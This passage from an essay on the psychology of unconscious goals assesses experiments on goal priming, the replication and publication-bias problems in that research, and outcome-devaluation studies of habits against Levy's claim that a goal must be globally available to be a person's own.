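Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, used masked pictures of money instead of masked words. Eighteen people each lay in a brain scanner holding a handgrip. On each trial, a picture of a one-pound or one-penny coin appeared between two masking images for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The person then squeezed the grip, which raised the fluid in a thermometer on the screen. The higher the fluid rose, the larger the share of the coin they would keep. Each person did 270 trials, 45 for each combination of coin and duration.

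People squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not at 17, the pound also produced a larger skin response (a sign of arousal) and more activity in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region involved in reward.

Afterwards the researchers showed people the same masked coins again and asked them to identify each one, guessing if they had seen nothing. At 17 milliseconds all eighteen people performed at chance. At 50 milliseconds only six did, although people reported seeing almost nothing, so the others must have picked up some information without experiencing it as seeing. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases where people performed at chance (51% correct), and still found that they gripped harder for the pound.

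This result bears on Levy's premise that a content must be broadcast before it can interact with the full range of a person's beliefs, values and goals. The worth of a coin that people couldn't see affected how hard they worked, so an unbroadcast content apparently interacted with at least one of their values. But preferring a pound to a penny is a very small part of anyone's values. The experiment did not test whether a hidden coin would still make people work harder if, say, the money had been stolen from a friend.

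The participants were also aware of the goal. The written instructions read "the more you squeeze the more money you win!", and everyone was trying to win money, but they didn't know how much was at stake.

### Is unconscious goal pursuit flexible?

Levy predicts that behaviour without awareness will be rigid. Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman (2009) argued in *Automatic and flexible* that primed goals are flexible, because a goal is of little use if it cannot cope with change. They used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and are told only whether each choice was right, not what the rule is. After a while the rule changes without warning, and a rigid person goes on using the old one. Students primed with achievement words adapted better than the comparison group. A further study used a variant of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people have to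 learn from wins and losses which decks are worth choosing.

*Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments* (Eitam, Hassin and Schul, 2008) reports two experiments, with very different tasks, in which priming helped people learn the structure of environments that were completely new to them. These results challenge the common view that an unconscious goal can only trigger actions a person has already learned.

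These results don't count strongly against Levy, because the flexible behaviour was conscious. A student sorting cards sees the cards, hears that she was wrong and knows that she is supposed to find the rule, so all of this information is in her workspace. The prime may have made her try harder at a task she was doing consciously, and Levy would expect conscious effort to be flexible. The mouse test has a similar weakness, since the participants knew about the lottery.

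A stronger test uses a hidden goal that has nothing to do with the conscious task, or works against it. Custers and Aarts describe an experiment by Lau and Passingham in which a visible cue told people to judge a word by its sound or by its meaning, and sometimes a hidden cue for the other task came first. Brain activity then increased in areas serving the hidden cue's task and decreased in areas serving the task people were consciously trying to do. In *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function*, Marien, Custers and colleagues reported six experiments in which hidden primes for goals such as socialising, or for one of the participant's own goals, made people worse at an unrelated task that required mental control.

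Trying harder at the conscious task probably wouldn't make people worse at it, so these experiments are better evidence that something other than the conscious goal was active. However, they show only interference with the task, not people working around obstacles to reach a hidden goal. If asked, the participants could presumably also have named their personal goal or said that they liked seeing their friends.

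### Three kinds of unawareness

Suppose a man walking past a bakery goes in to buy bread. He may not have noticed the smell from the door, or he may have noticed it without realising that it made him want bread. In either case, he knows that he is buying bread. It would be much stranger if he stood at the counter and could not say what he had come for.

A participant in a priming experiment may be unaware of the prime, of the prime's influence, or of the goal. Researchers often call behaviour "non-conscious" just because the person is unaware of the influence. *Non-conscious processes in changing health-related behaviour*, a conceptual analysis, uses the term when a person is unaware of the causal link between a stimulus and her behaviour, and treats awareness as a matter of degree. This definition is reasonable for designing health campaigns. But a goal could be unavailable only if the person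 was unaware of the goal itself and a direct question failed to bring it to mind.

| Experiment | Did people see the prime? | Did they know it influenced them? | Could they name the goal during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement words before puzzles or card sorting | Yes | No, according to interviews afterwards | Not tested, but they knew what the task required |
| Cooperation words before the fishing game | Yes | No, according to interviews afterwards | Not tested |
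| Hidden coins | Not at the shorter durations | No, when they could not see the coin | Yes, the instructions stated it |
| Hidden exertion words | No | No | Not tested, but they knew they had to squeeze |
| Hidden words about socialising | No | No | Not tested, but they knew about the party |

In the earlier work, students who could see the word "achieve" might have consciously decided to do well. Hiding the prime answers that objection, but it does not show whether people know what they are trying to do once the goal is active. *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2018) compared barely visible and fully visible effort words and found that both strengthened people's grip.

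The fishing game came closer to measuring awareness of the goal. Afterwards, students rated how hard they had tried to cooperate. These ratings matched the number of fish they had put back among students who had been told to cooperate, but not among those who had only been primed. This suggests that the primed students had a poor idea of how cooperative they had been. But a person can misjudge how hard she tried and still know what she was trying to do. A dieter, for example, may overestimate how hard she tried to eat less while knowing that this was her goal.

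Custers and Aarts offer more general evidence from studies with hidden primes, most of which ask people afterwards how motivated they were to pursue the goal. People who worked harder usually report more motivation, but the prime doesn't change the reports. Custers and Aarts conclude that the prime does not work by making people conscious of their motivation, and that people may infer their motivation later from what they did.

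The same evidence also fits people who know their goal but don't know that a hidden word strengthened it. The studies may also have been too small to detect an effect on reported motivation. Suppose a prime raises effort by a third of a standard deviation, and reported motivation has a correlation of 0.3 with effort. If the prime affects reports only through effort, it should raise them by about a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, far more than these studies had. Custers and colleagues later acknowledged that researchers who use such checks treat the failure to find an effect as evidence of unawareness. They added that participants may have forgotten earlier parts of the study, or may not want to admit to having been influenced.

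The obvious test would be to interrupt people during the task and ask what they were trying to do. A student working on a word puzzle would probably say she was trying to find as many words as she could. If so, her goal was accessible, regardless of what made her pursue it so hard.

### Were these goals there already?

Students who agree to take part in an experiment usually want to do reasonably well in it, so achievement words may have strengthened a goal they already had. Parris, Bate and colleagues (2012) explained their own results this way in *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task*. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, which is hard when the word names a different colour. Primes such as "fast" and "hurry" sped up responses on these difficult trials but slowed them on the easy ones. Parris and colleagues concluded that the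 primes had helped people maintain the goal of the task.

Other results suggest that a prime's effect depends on what the person already wants. Weingarten and colleagues note that priming people with drinks affects how much they drink only if they are thirsty. Hart and Albarracín (2009), in *The Effects of Chronic Achievement Motivation and Achievement Primes*, measured how much people generally cared about achievement before showing them achievement words. The words led those who cared a lot to pursue achievement and those who cared little to pursue fun. In Custers and Aarts's theory, a goal that a prime triggers usually "preexists" as something the person desires.

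This is good evidence that primed goals belong to the people who pursue them. The effect of the word "achieve" depended a lot on what each person cared about, which we would not expect if the word had simply forced a goal on them from outside. But this also makes it more likely that the goals were globally available, because thirsty people know they are thirsty and ambitious students can usually say they want to succeed.

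Custers and Aarts do accept that a prime can create a new desire if it presents an outcome with something pleasant. The exertion words did this, but only for people who had already been told to squeeze. People may also be able to report such a desire. *The Addict in Us all*, a paper on addiction and self-control, describes an earlier study by Custers and Aarts in which people said they wanted to pursue a goal more after hidden words had paired it with positive feeling.

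An older theory also suggests that people could have had a goal all along without being able to report it. Custers and colleagues review research on "implicit motives", lasting dispositions to seek achievement, power or friendly company. According to this theory, they form before a child can talk, so adults find them hard to put into words. Psychologists measure them indirectly, for example through the stories people tell about pictures, and these measures can predict behaviour that people's own descriptions of their motives do not.

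A woman might tell stories full of striving but sincerely say that she doesn't care about success. She might then have a motive that direct questions wouldn't reveal. If achievement words strengthened that motive, they would be acting on something that was her own but not globally available. But a general disposition to seek success is not a represented outcome that guides what she does on a particular afternoon. That outcome might be finishing the puzzle, a goal she could report immediately.

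## Have the goal-priming findings been replicated?

Close replications of goal-priming experiments have mostly found no effect, but reviews that average the results of many experiments find a small to moderate one. Selective publication could explain much of this disagreement, because researchers and journals tend to publish the experiments that found an effect.

### Direct replications

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated parts of two 2001 experiments by Bargh and colleagues that used achievement words and word puzzles. In the first replication, 98 students at the University of California, San Diego solved a puzzle that contained either achievement words or neutral ones. Each student drew this puzzle sealed from a box, so the experimenter could not know which kind they had. The students then had ten minutes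 to find 30 hidden words in three more puzzles. The primed students found 17.8 words on average and the others 19.4. This difference was in the opposite direction to the predicted effect and small enough to be due to chance.

The second replication tested more directly whether the priming words had triggered a goal, because it included the five-minute delay that had more than doubled their effect in 2001. Among Harris and colleagues' 66 students, the primed group averaged 19.28 words and the control group 19.29.

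Psychologists usually express such differences as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Harris and colleagues estimate that d was 0.70 in the first of the 2001 experiments. If that was the true effect, their two experiments had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect was 0.2, each had less than a 20% chance. The replications are therefore good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a small one. The first 2001 experiment, with 78 students, could not have reliably detected a small effect either.

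John Bargh, who reviewed the replication paper, suggested that it might matter that the experimenter had waited outside the room. Harris and colleagues answered that other researchers had reported priming effects over the internet, with no experimenter present. They also objected that in the original study, Bargh's team had apparently used only one priming puzzle for each group, and one of the two may simply have been better practice for the puzzles that followed. Harris and colleagues used five versions for each group.

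FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 experiments, so the findings on cooperation, persistence and going back to an interrupted task may never have been independently tested. One of the findings on flexibility has been tested. Eitam and colleagues had reported that priming helped people learn in new environments. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, mention that a large, preregistered attempt to repeat this work also failed. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data.)

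A much larger set of replications covers social priming in general, including claims such as that people do better at a trivia quiz after thinking about professors. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 70 close replications of 49 findings. The replications involved about 30,000 people, ten times as many as the original studies. Only 12 of the 70 produced a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications whose teams included an author of the original study, and the average effect size (d) in those 18 was 0.40. In the 52 replications by independent teams, it was 0.002.

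Mac Giolla and colleagues give no separate result for goals, so the figure of 0 out of 52 doesn't apply to goal priming specifically. The replicators may also have chosen findings they already doubted. But the review weakens a common defence, that priming depends on subtle features of the setting that outsiders fail to reproduce. If priming worked in some settings and not in others, the independent results should have varied more than expected by chance, and they didn't.

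### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis by Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 effects of words connected with an action or a goal. The average effect size (d) was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. They also tested for publication bias and found that it had inflated this average only slightly.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, expanded the same collection to 862 effects from 351 studies. They included pictures as well as words, and primes such as money or God that don't point to any particular behaviour. The average effect was 0.37 overall and 0.34 for "behavioural" primes such as "achieve", the category closest to goal priming.

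Dai and colleagues looked for publication bias in several ways and found signs of it. Among behavioural primes, for example, published effects averaged 0.38 and unpublished ones 0.23. Statisticians have methods for estimating what the average would have been without such bias, but the answer depends heavily on the method:

- One method uses the tendency of small experiments to report bigger effects, and estimates what an extremely large experiment would find. For behavioural primes it gave 0.10, which does not differ significantly from zero.
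- A second method assumes that researchers hold back many non-significant results but publish significant ones whether or not they go in the expected direction. Assuming severe bias of this kind, the estimate was 0.24.
- If researchers instead favour only significant results in the expected direction, the second method gave 0.02.
- A third method takes account of the fact that some effects come from the same study. It gave 0.14 even under extreme bias.

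Dai and colleagues prefer the assumption behind the figure of 0.24, because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones. But a literature can contain some negative results and still over-represent positive ones. A researcher who expects the word "achieve" to improve performance has more reason to write up an improvement than a decline. Dai and colleagues also report that the third method left a significant effect when they assumed a severe preference for positive results, so the corrections are inconclusive, although they make 0.34 look too high.

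Preregistered studies should suffer less from these problems, and their average effect was 0.02. Dai and colleagues consider this inconclusive because it rests on only 13 effects, most of them from replications. They add that replicators also make choices that can hide an effect, and that failed replications may now be easier to publish than successful ones. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which is compatible with a small effect but not with one of 0.37.

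### How selective publication inflates an effect

Suppose achievement words improve performance by only 0.2 standard deviations, and 100 laboratories each test this with 20 people in the primed group and 20 in the comparison group. With groups this small, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A laboratory that measured the effect as exactly 0.2 would therefore count as a failure to replicate.

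Chance will push some of the results far above the true value. About nine of the 100 laboratories will find a significant improvement, and the average effect in those nine will be about 0.8. If only those nine publish, readers will see nine successes out of nine and an effect four times its real size. A meta-analysis of the nine will produce the same inflated estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

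If the words had no effect, two or three of the 100 laboratories would still find a significant improvement, and the average effect they found would also be nearly 0.8. The published effect would therefore look almost the same whether the true effect was small or zero. Distinguishing between the two requires the unpublished results or new experiments that researchers will report whatever the outcome.

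Actual publication is less selective than this, since the meta-analyses include many non-significant results, but it still exaggerates effects. The replications are consistent with this. In the studies Mac Giolla and colleagues examined, the original experiments had a median of 57 participants and an average effect of 0.72, compared with 0.14 in the replications.

The dispute about priming at work is over the same point. In a typical experiment, call-centre fundraisers saw a photograph of a woman winning a race, and researchers recorded how much money they raised. In *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found an average d of 0.44 across 43 effects on work-related behaviour. The average was 0.67 in workplaces and similar settings outside the laboratory. Primes that matched the task, such as a photograph of people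 telephoning donors, had an effect of 0.91, but that figure comes from three effects and 152 people.

Shanks and Vadillo had already examined 13 such field effects and found a similar average, 0.64, but the smallest experiments had the largest effects. The two correction methods they considered most suitable gave 0.30 and −0.71, and neither showed a reliable benefit, though they attach no meaning to the negative value itself. With the typical 30 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least 0.65. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explicitly set goals had an average effect of 0.34, and it would be strange if a photograph of a runner had about twice the effect of an explicit goal.

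Latham and colleagues agreed that the field experiments were too small, and called the possibility of publication bias among so few of them "self-evident". But they argued that combining experiments makes up for small samples, and that the results agree with laboratory results and with what is known about conscious goals. They also cited an outside researcher who had found negligible bias in the earlier version of the whole meta-analysis, though she had not examined the field experiments separately. Combining experiments reduces random error, but it can't include results that nobody reported, and their update adds no new correction for bias.

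| Meta-analysis | Effects | Average d | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and colleagues, action and goal words | 352 | 0.33 to 0.35 | Only slightly lower, by their own tests |
| Dai and colleagues, behavioural primes | 495 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Shanks and Vadillo, field experiments | 13 | 0.64 | −0.71 and 0.30 |
| Latham and colleagues, field experiments | 11 | 0.67 | No new correction |

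### Does the effect depend on what people value?

Primes seemed to work only on people who already wanted the outcome, which was one reason to think that primed goals belong to the people who pursue them. The meta-analyses offer some support for this pattern. In Weingarten and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.06 where people placed a low value on the goal, compared with 0.33 where the experimenters had not tried to change its value. Dai and colleagues found a similar drop for behavioural primes, from 0.38 to −0.45, but not for primes like money or God.

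This second result is fragile. Only eight of the 862 effects involved a lowered value, and those eight were split between the two types of prime. Raising the value of a goal made almost no difference, although a goal should become stronger when it is more valuable. Dai and colleagues also found no clear evidence that a delay, or a chance to satisfy the goal, changed the effect of behavioural primes differently from that of other primes.

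Even if the drop is real, it may not show that an unconscious goal responded to a person's values. Dai and colleagues point out that a disincentive may lead people to suppress a behaviour consciously, whether or not the prime had triggered a goal. For example, a student primed to cooperate may see that the other player is getting far more of the money and decide not to cooperate. Her values then affect her behaviour because she is aware of the unfairness, which is what Levy would predict.

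### Criticism in 2026 and Latham's answer

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack runs Replication Index, a website about how well findings in psychology replicate. In *Priming*, an article published there in August 2026, he argues that Dai and colleagues weren't justified in calling priming robust. His main objection is that an average above zero doesn't identify any experiment that reliably works. A researcher planning a new study needs a prediction interval, a range that shows how large or small the next effect might be, and Dai and colleagues don't give one. Before any correction for bias, their estimates of how much the true effects vary imply that 95% of those effects lie between about −0.4 and 1.15, and that almost one in five is below zero.

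Schimmack also objects to a double standard in which positive results count as evidence even without preregistration, while preregistered failures count as inconclusive. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that the field should be reassured. It doesn't show that every priming effect is false, and he accepts that some may be real. An earlier post, Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work*, is less careful. It consists largely of an assessment by ChatGPT, and it emphasizes that one correction allows an overall effect as small as 0.025, which is the lower end of the confidence interval around an estimate of 0.152.

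In Replication Index's *Gary Latham*, also from August, Schimmack examined the workplace studies. By his count, 78% of the effects from Latham and his collaborators were significant, compared with 24% of those from other laboratories. He also looked at four experiments in which Latham and a colleague tested whether primes work better when people receive feedback on their performance. Among people who received no feedback, the average effect was 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero.

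He asked Latham whether there were unpublished failures. Latham answered on 30 July 2026 that there were none: "All my priming studies worked probably because I do pilot studies". A pilot study may help a researcher choose a better photograph, but a small experiment can still miss a real effect by chance. The first call-centre experiment had an effect size of 0.49. One of the experiments that followed it had only 20 participants and produced a significant result, though its chance of doing so was less than one in five if the true effect size was 0.49.

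### Did the experiments measure awareness properly?

Even if a large, preregistered experiment found a goal-priming effect, researchers would still have to show that people were unaware of whatever they were said to be unaware of. The usual methods for showing this are weak.

The most common check is a questionnaire at the end that moves from general to specific questions. Harris and colleagues asked students what they thought the experiment was about, whether one task might have affected another, and how the first puzzle might relate to the later ones. Three of the 106 students in their first experiment worked out the hypothesis, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. But these questions are about the influence of the words, so a student could pass the check without anyone asking her what she had been trying to do.

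Only 38% of the effects that Dai and colleagues collected came from studies that used a questionnaire to check for awareness, and 84% involved primes that people could see. The average effect was about the same with and without the questionnaire, perhaps because awareness made no difference or because the questionnaires failed to detect it.

Experiments with hidden primes usually test whether people can identify them, but people may fail because the test is too hard. In 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could follow an instruction they hadn't seen. They flashed the word "add" or another instruction, then a pair of digits such as 2 and 3, all too briefly to see. People then responded faster to a visible 5, but only if the hidden instruction had been to add. This would be a serious problem for global workspace theory, because under that theory separate processes need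 the workspace to combine an instruction with new information in this way.

To check awareness, the researchers had asked people to guess which pair of digits from 1 to 5 had appeared. A random guess had only a 4% chance of being correct. Someone who had glimpsed the 2 but not the 3 would usually guess wrong and count as having seen nothing. The test also left out the instruction.

Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024), with three times as many trials, visibility ratings after each one, and better tests of awareness at the end. They found no effect, either in this experiment or in a second one closer to the original design. Both experiments tested a hidden instruction rather than a primed desire, but an instruction to add is a simple goal, and following it would have required the kind of flexibility that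 Levy denies to unconscious processes.

Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to get 126 usable participants for their first experiment. They excluded 74 for identifying the hidden stimuli better than chance. Excluding people this way creates a problem known as regression to the mean. Suppose that everyone sees the primes slightly and can identify them 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On a test with 40 trials, nearly a third of them will score 50% or less by chance. A researcher who keeps only those people will describe them as unaware, although they would probably score about 55% on a second test. Any effect of the primes on this group could come from what they saw. Tal and Mudrik note that this problem does not affect their conclusion, since it could only have produced a false positive and they found no effect.

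Pessiglione and colleagues repeated their analysis of the hidden-coin experiment using only the cases where people had performed at chance, but some of those people may have seen a little and been unlucky on the test. The result for coins shown for 17 milliseconds is more reliable because the researchers didn't have to select anyone by test score.

### What goal priming can show about ownership

If goal priming is real, its importance depends on which version of it replicates. Suppose researchers could reliably show that a hidden word makes people pursue something they already want, in ways they have never practised and at the expense of what they are consciously trying to do. This would count against Levy's premise about broadcasting. There would also be a good case that the goal was the person's own, because it would depend on her existing desires. But the result would refute the weak claim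 only if she also couldn't name the goal when asked.

The evidence doesn't yet establish even the first part of this. Two direct replications failed to reproduce the best-known achievement effect, including the version with a delay that seemed to show that a goal was operating. The averages in the meta-analyses may reflect some real effects, but nobody can yet say with confidence which experiments produce them. Goal priming therefore can't serve as a counterexample to the claim that a goal must be globally available to be one's own. The evidence doesn't support the claim either, since people may have inaccessible goals that a few words in a puzzle are too weak to trigger.

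## Do habits and skills pursue goals the person is not thinking about?

Habits have an advantage over goal priming as a source of counterexamples, because we know without experiments that they exist. People lock the front door, brush their teeth and drive to work while thinking about other things. Psychologists can also test whether an outcome guides an action without asking anyone about it, using a method developed for rats.

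### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing, and the food may only have strengthened this link in the past. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the rat stops wanting the food.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and the others averse to the free food. In experiments like this, researchers create the aversion by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats the food, which makes it ill. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for it. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

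Both groups had learned to avoid a food, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. The rats also received no food during the test, so they couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting. A bare link between the lever and pressing contains no information about food, so the new aversion could not have changed it. Some representation of the outcome was therefore guiding the rats, as a goal requires.

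After long enough training, however, rats keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value, and a habit if it doesn't.

An animal that keeps working for a devalued outcome may have no goal, or it may have a goal but rely on an out-of-date idea of what the outcome is worth. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which thirsty rats worked for a sugar solution and then became ill once. They later pressed the lever as much as before, unless they had tasted the solution again in the meantime. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste something again to learn that it no longer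 likes it. Robert Rescorla found a devaluation effect without the second taste, which Balleine and colleagues think is because the last action before the food responds to devaluation more directly than earlier ones.

### Can practice remove the goal from a person's action?

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the test for 32 people. Each person lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button as often as they liked while an abstract image was on the screen. One image meant they could earn M&Ms, and another meant corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and people afterwards ate what they had earned. Half the people did two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half did twelve sessions over three days.

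The experimenters then asked everyone to eat one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and tested them for three minutes without rewards. People with one day of training now pressed less for the food they were tired of. Those with three days of training kept pressing for both, as the overtrained rats had.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect of practice. De Wit and colleagues failed to find it in five experiments, which used several tasks and included two close replications of the original.

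| Task in de Wit and colleagues | People | Less practice | More practice | After one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Responding fell by 74% for the harmless signal and 2% for the other |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Responding fell by 79% for the harmless signal and not at all for the other |
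| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per image | 160 trials per image | People responded mainly for the coins that still had value |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | People pressed less for the snack they were full of |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | People pressed less for the snack they were full of |

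More practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to the outcome's value in any of the five experiments. De Wit and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because people did make some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and a few days of practice may be too short for habits to form. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

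The Amsterdam experiment also included four questions about how automatic the pressing had felt. People who had trained for three days agreed more strongly than the other group that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". This is weak evidence, because the two groups did not differ reliably on the four questions together. But it is what we would expect if practice can allow a goal to keep guiding what a person does after she stops thinking about it.

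Two more teams failed to repeat Tricomi and colleagues' result, one of them with people in a scanner. Both found that many participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, even with only one day of training, and suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubt this explanation. Someone who is full of corn chips may still want to earn more for later, or may think that a high score will please the experimenter. Such a person is pursuing a goal, even though the test classifies her behaviour as a habit.

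They therefore used money instead of food, and told people that one of the two outcomes would now lose them money. Among 107 students, three days of practice again made people no less flexible than one day. A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who had clearly changed their behaviour and 36 who had changed it less. The 36 rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant than the 71 did, and some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. They had not planned these analyses, and the correlation in their own data was modest (0.32). But these results suggest that some of the people who seemed to be acting without a goal still wanted the outcome.

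Habits can be induced in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in daily life, in which longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were the most likely to remain goal-directed, although they had practised more than the others.

### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits but suppress them whenever they have time to think. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this by making people respond quickly. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they had learned the keys, after about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two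 of the images, and both groups learned the new keys.

In the test, people had to press a key in time with the last of four tones. The experimenters varied how long before that tone the image appeared, and so how long people had to prepare. When there was little time, the group with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, which summarises the experiment, this difference disappeared when people had more than 600 milliseconds. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that seeing the image automatically prompts people to prepare the old response, and that a slower process replaces it with the right one if there is time.

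This is good evidence for habits in the strict sense, but not for a hidden goal. Everyone in the experiment was trying to press the correct key and had shown that they knew which one it was. Pressing the old key served none of their aims. The image had come to trigger a movement, which happened before anything could stop it.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, asked whether a time limit would also make people respond for outcomes they no longer wanted. Over six days, 57 people each completed 1,440 trials of a game. They played a character called Sam, who contacted organisations by phone or bicycle and was rewarded with either company or time in nature. Then 28 people learned that two organisations now wanted Sam to contact them differently. The other 29 learned that Sam was bored with one of the rewards and that they should stop responding for it.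 Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

In the first group, the result resembled Hardwick and colleagues'. Old responses were about 28 percentage points less common when people had the most time than when they had the least. In the second group, people held back on about 83% of the trials for the unwanted reward even when they had the least time, and more time helped them distinguish the two rewards only slightly. Their knowledge of which organisation led to which reward fell from 93% correct at the start to 79% before the test, so forgetting may have caused some of their errors. People who remembered less also made more errors, once Rafei and colleagues excluded two who seemed to have done the opposite of what the instructions asked.

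It therefore seems much easier to catch people making an old movement than to catch them pursuing an old outcome.

### Is there a goal in a habit?

These experiments create a dilemma for anyone who uses habits to argue against the weak claim (that a goal must be accessible to be the person's own). If we define habits strictly, as responses that a cue triggers directly, they contain no goal. De Houwer (2019) points out in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that this follows from the definition, because calling a behaviour stimulus-driven implies that no goal representation causes it. Strict habits therefore can't refute the claim, since they involve no goal that could be both inaccessible and the person's own.

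In everyday speech, however, a habit is just something a person does regularly and without much thought, and such habits often do have goals. Kool and colleagues (2018) give the example of checking the traffic reports before leaving work, which helps a person plan the best route home. She may turn on the radio without thinking about why, but she would explain if a colleague asked. Her goal is accessible, so it fits the weak claim too.

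Strict habits might have goals after all. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits respond to how much a person values the outcome and how likely she thinks she is to achieve it. They suggest that the response may be slow because people pay less attention to the consequences of what they do routinely. Such delays can happen, since the rats kept working for the sugar solution until they had tasted it again.

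Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) disagree in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*. They accept that habits and goals interact, but argue that familiar places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger a habit without activating any goal, conscious or not. They distinguish this from the automatic pursuit of goals that social psychologists study, in which a goal is still supposed to drive the behavior.

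An experiment in a cinema illustrates the disagreement. According to de Wit and colleagues, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. People eating for the taste should have stopped in both places, but these people may have wanted something to do with their hands during the film, or felt that a visit to the cinema was incomplete without popcorn. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer and colleagues object more generally that Wood and colleagues dismissed explanations in terms of goals too easily.

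Such explanations are too easy to invent, because someone can nearly always think of a goal that a persistent behaviour might serve. To test one, we would have to name the goal in advance, remove its value and see whether the behaviour stops. If the cinema-goers stopped eating the popcorn when we gave them a rubber ball to squeeze, that would be evidence that they had been eating to keep their hands busy. If one of them sincerely denied this when we asked her directly, we would have evidence from her behaviour that she had the goal, and evidence from her denial that she couldn't report it.

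So devaluation could in principle reveal the kind of goal that a counterexample needs. The experiments described here were not looking for one, and some of their methods would make one harder to find. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, for example, left out 16 of their original 123 students because they could not say which image went with which outcome. This was sensible, since those students had probably not learned the task. But if any of them had nevertheless stopped pressing for the devalued outcome, we would want to know. (Even they would presumably have known that they were trying to win money.)

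The dilemma also weakens the objection to Levy that a habit can express who a person is because she once chose it deliberately. Suppose a woman took sugar in her coffee for twenty years and gave it up last week on her doctor's advice. This morning she put in a spoonful while talking to her son. If the cup and the sugar bowl triggered the movement, the action reflects what she used to want. Her earlier values explain how she got the habit, but they don't make this morning's spoonful an expression of what she wants now.

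### The absent-minded driver

The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of what he was doing. Armstrong thought that the man must have been perceiving the road, because otherwise he would have ended up in a ditch. In Armstrong's view, the driver lacked awareness of his own mental states. The story doesn't quite establish this, since the driver may have been aware of each bend and then forgotten it.

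His main goal, reaching the depot, is accessible for the same reason that the goal of getting home was accessible to the driver who listened to the radio. But he also has many smaller goals along the way. In *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2007) notes that a driver on a familiar route may be faintly conscious of intending to turn left after the petrol station, but not conscious at all of intending to slow down for a bend or change gear. She observes that even these goals can become conscious when something goes wrong. If the lorry driver brakes because the lorry in front is slowing down, and his own lorry doesn't respond, he will suddenly be very aware that he was trying to slow down. So his smaller goals were accessible too, although he wasn't accessing them.

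Action slips are harder to classify. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* describes someone who drives to work every morning. One day she sets out for the shops on the other side of town, but then realises that she has driven to her workplace.

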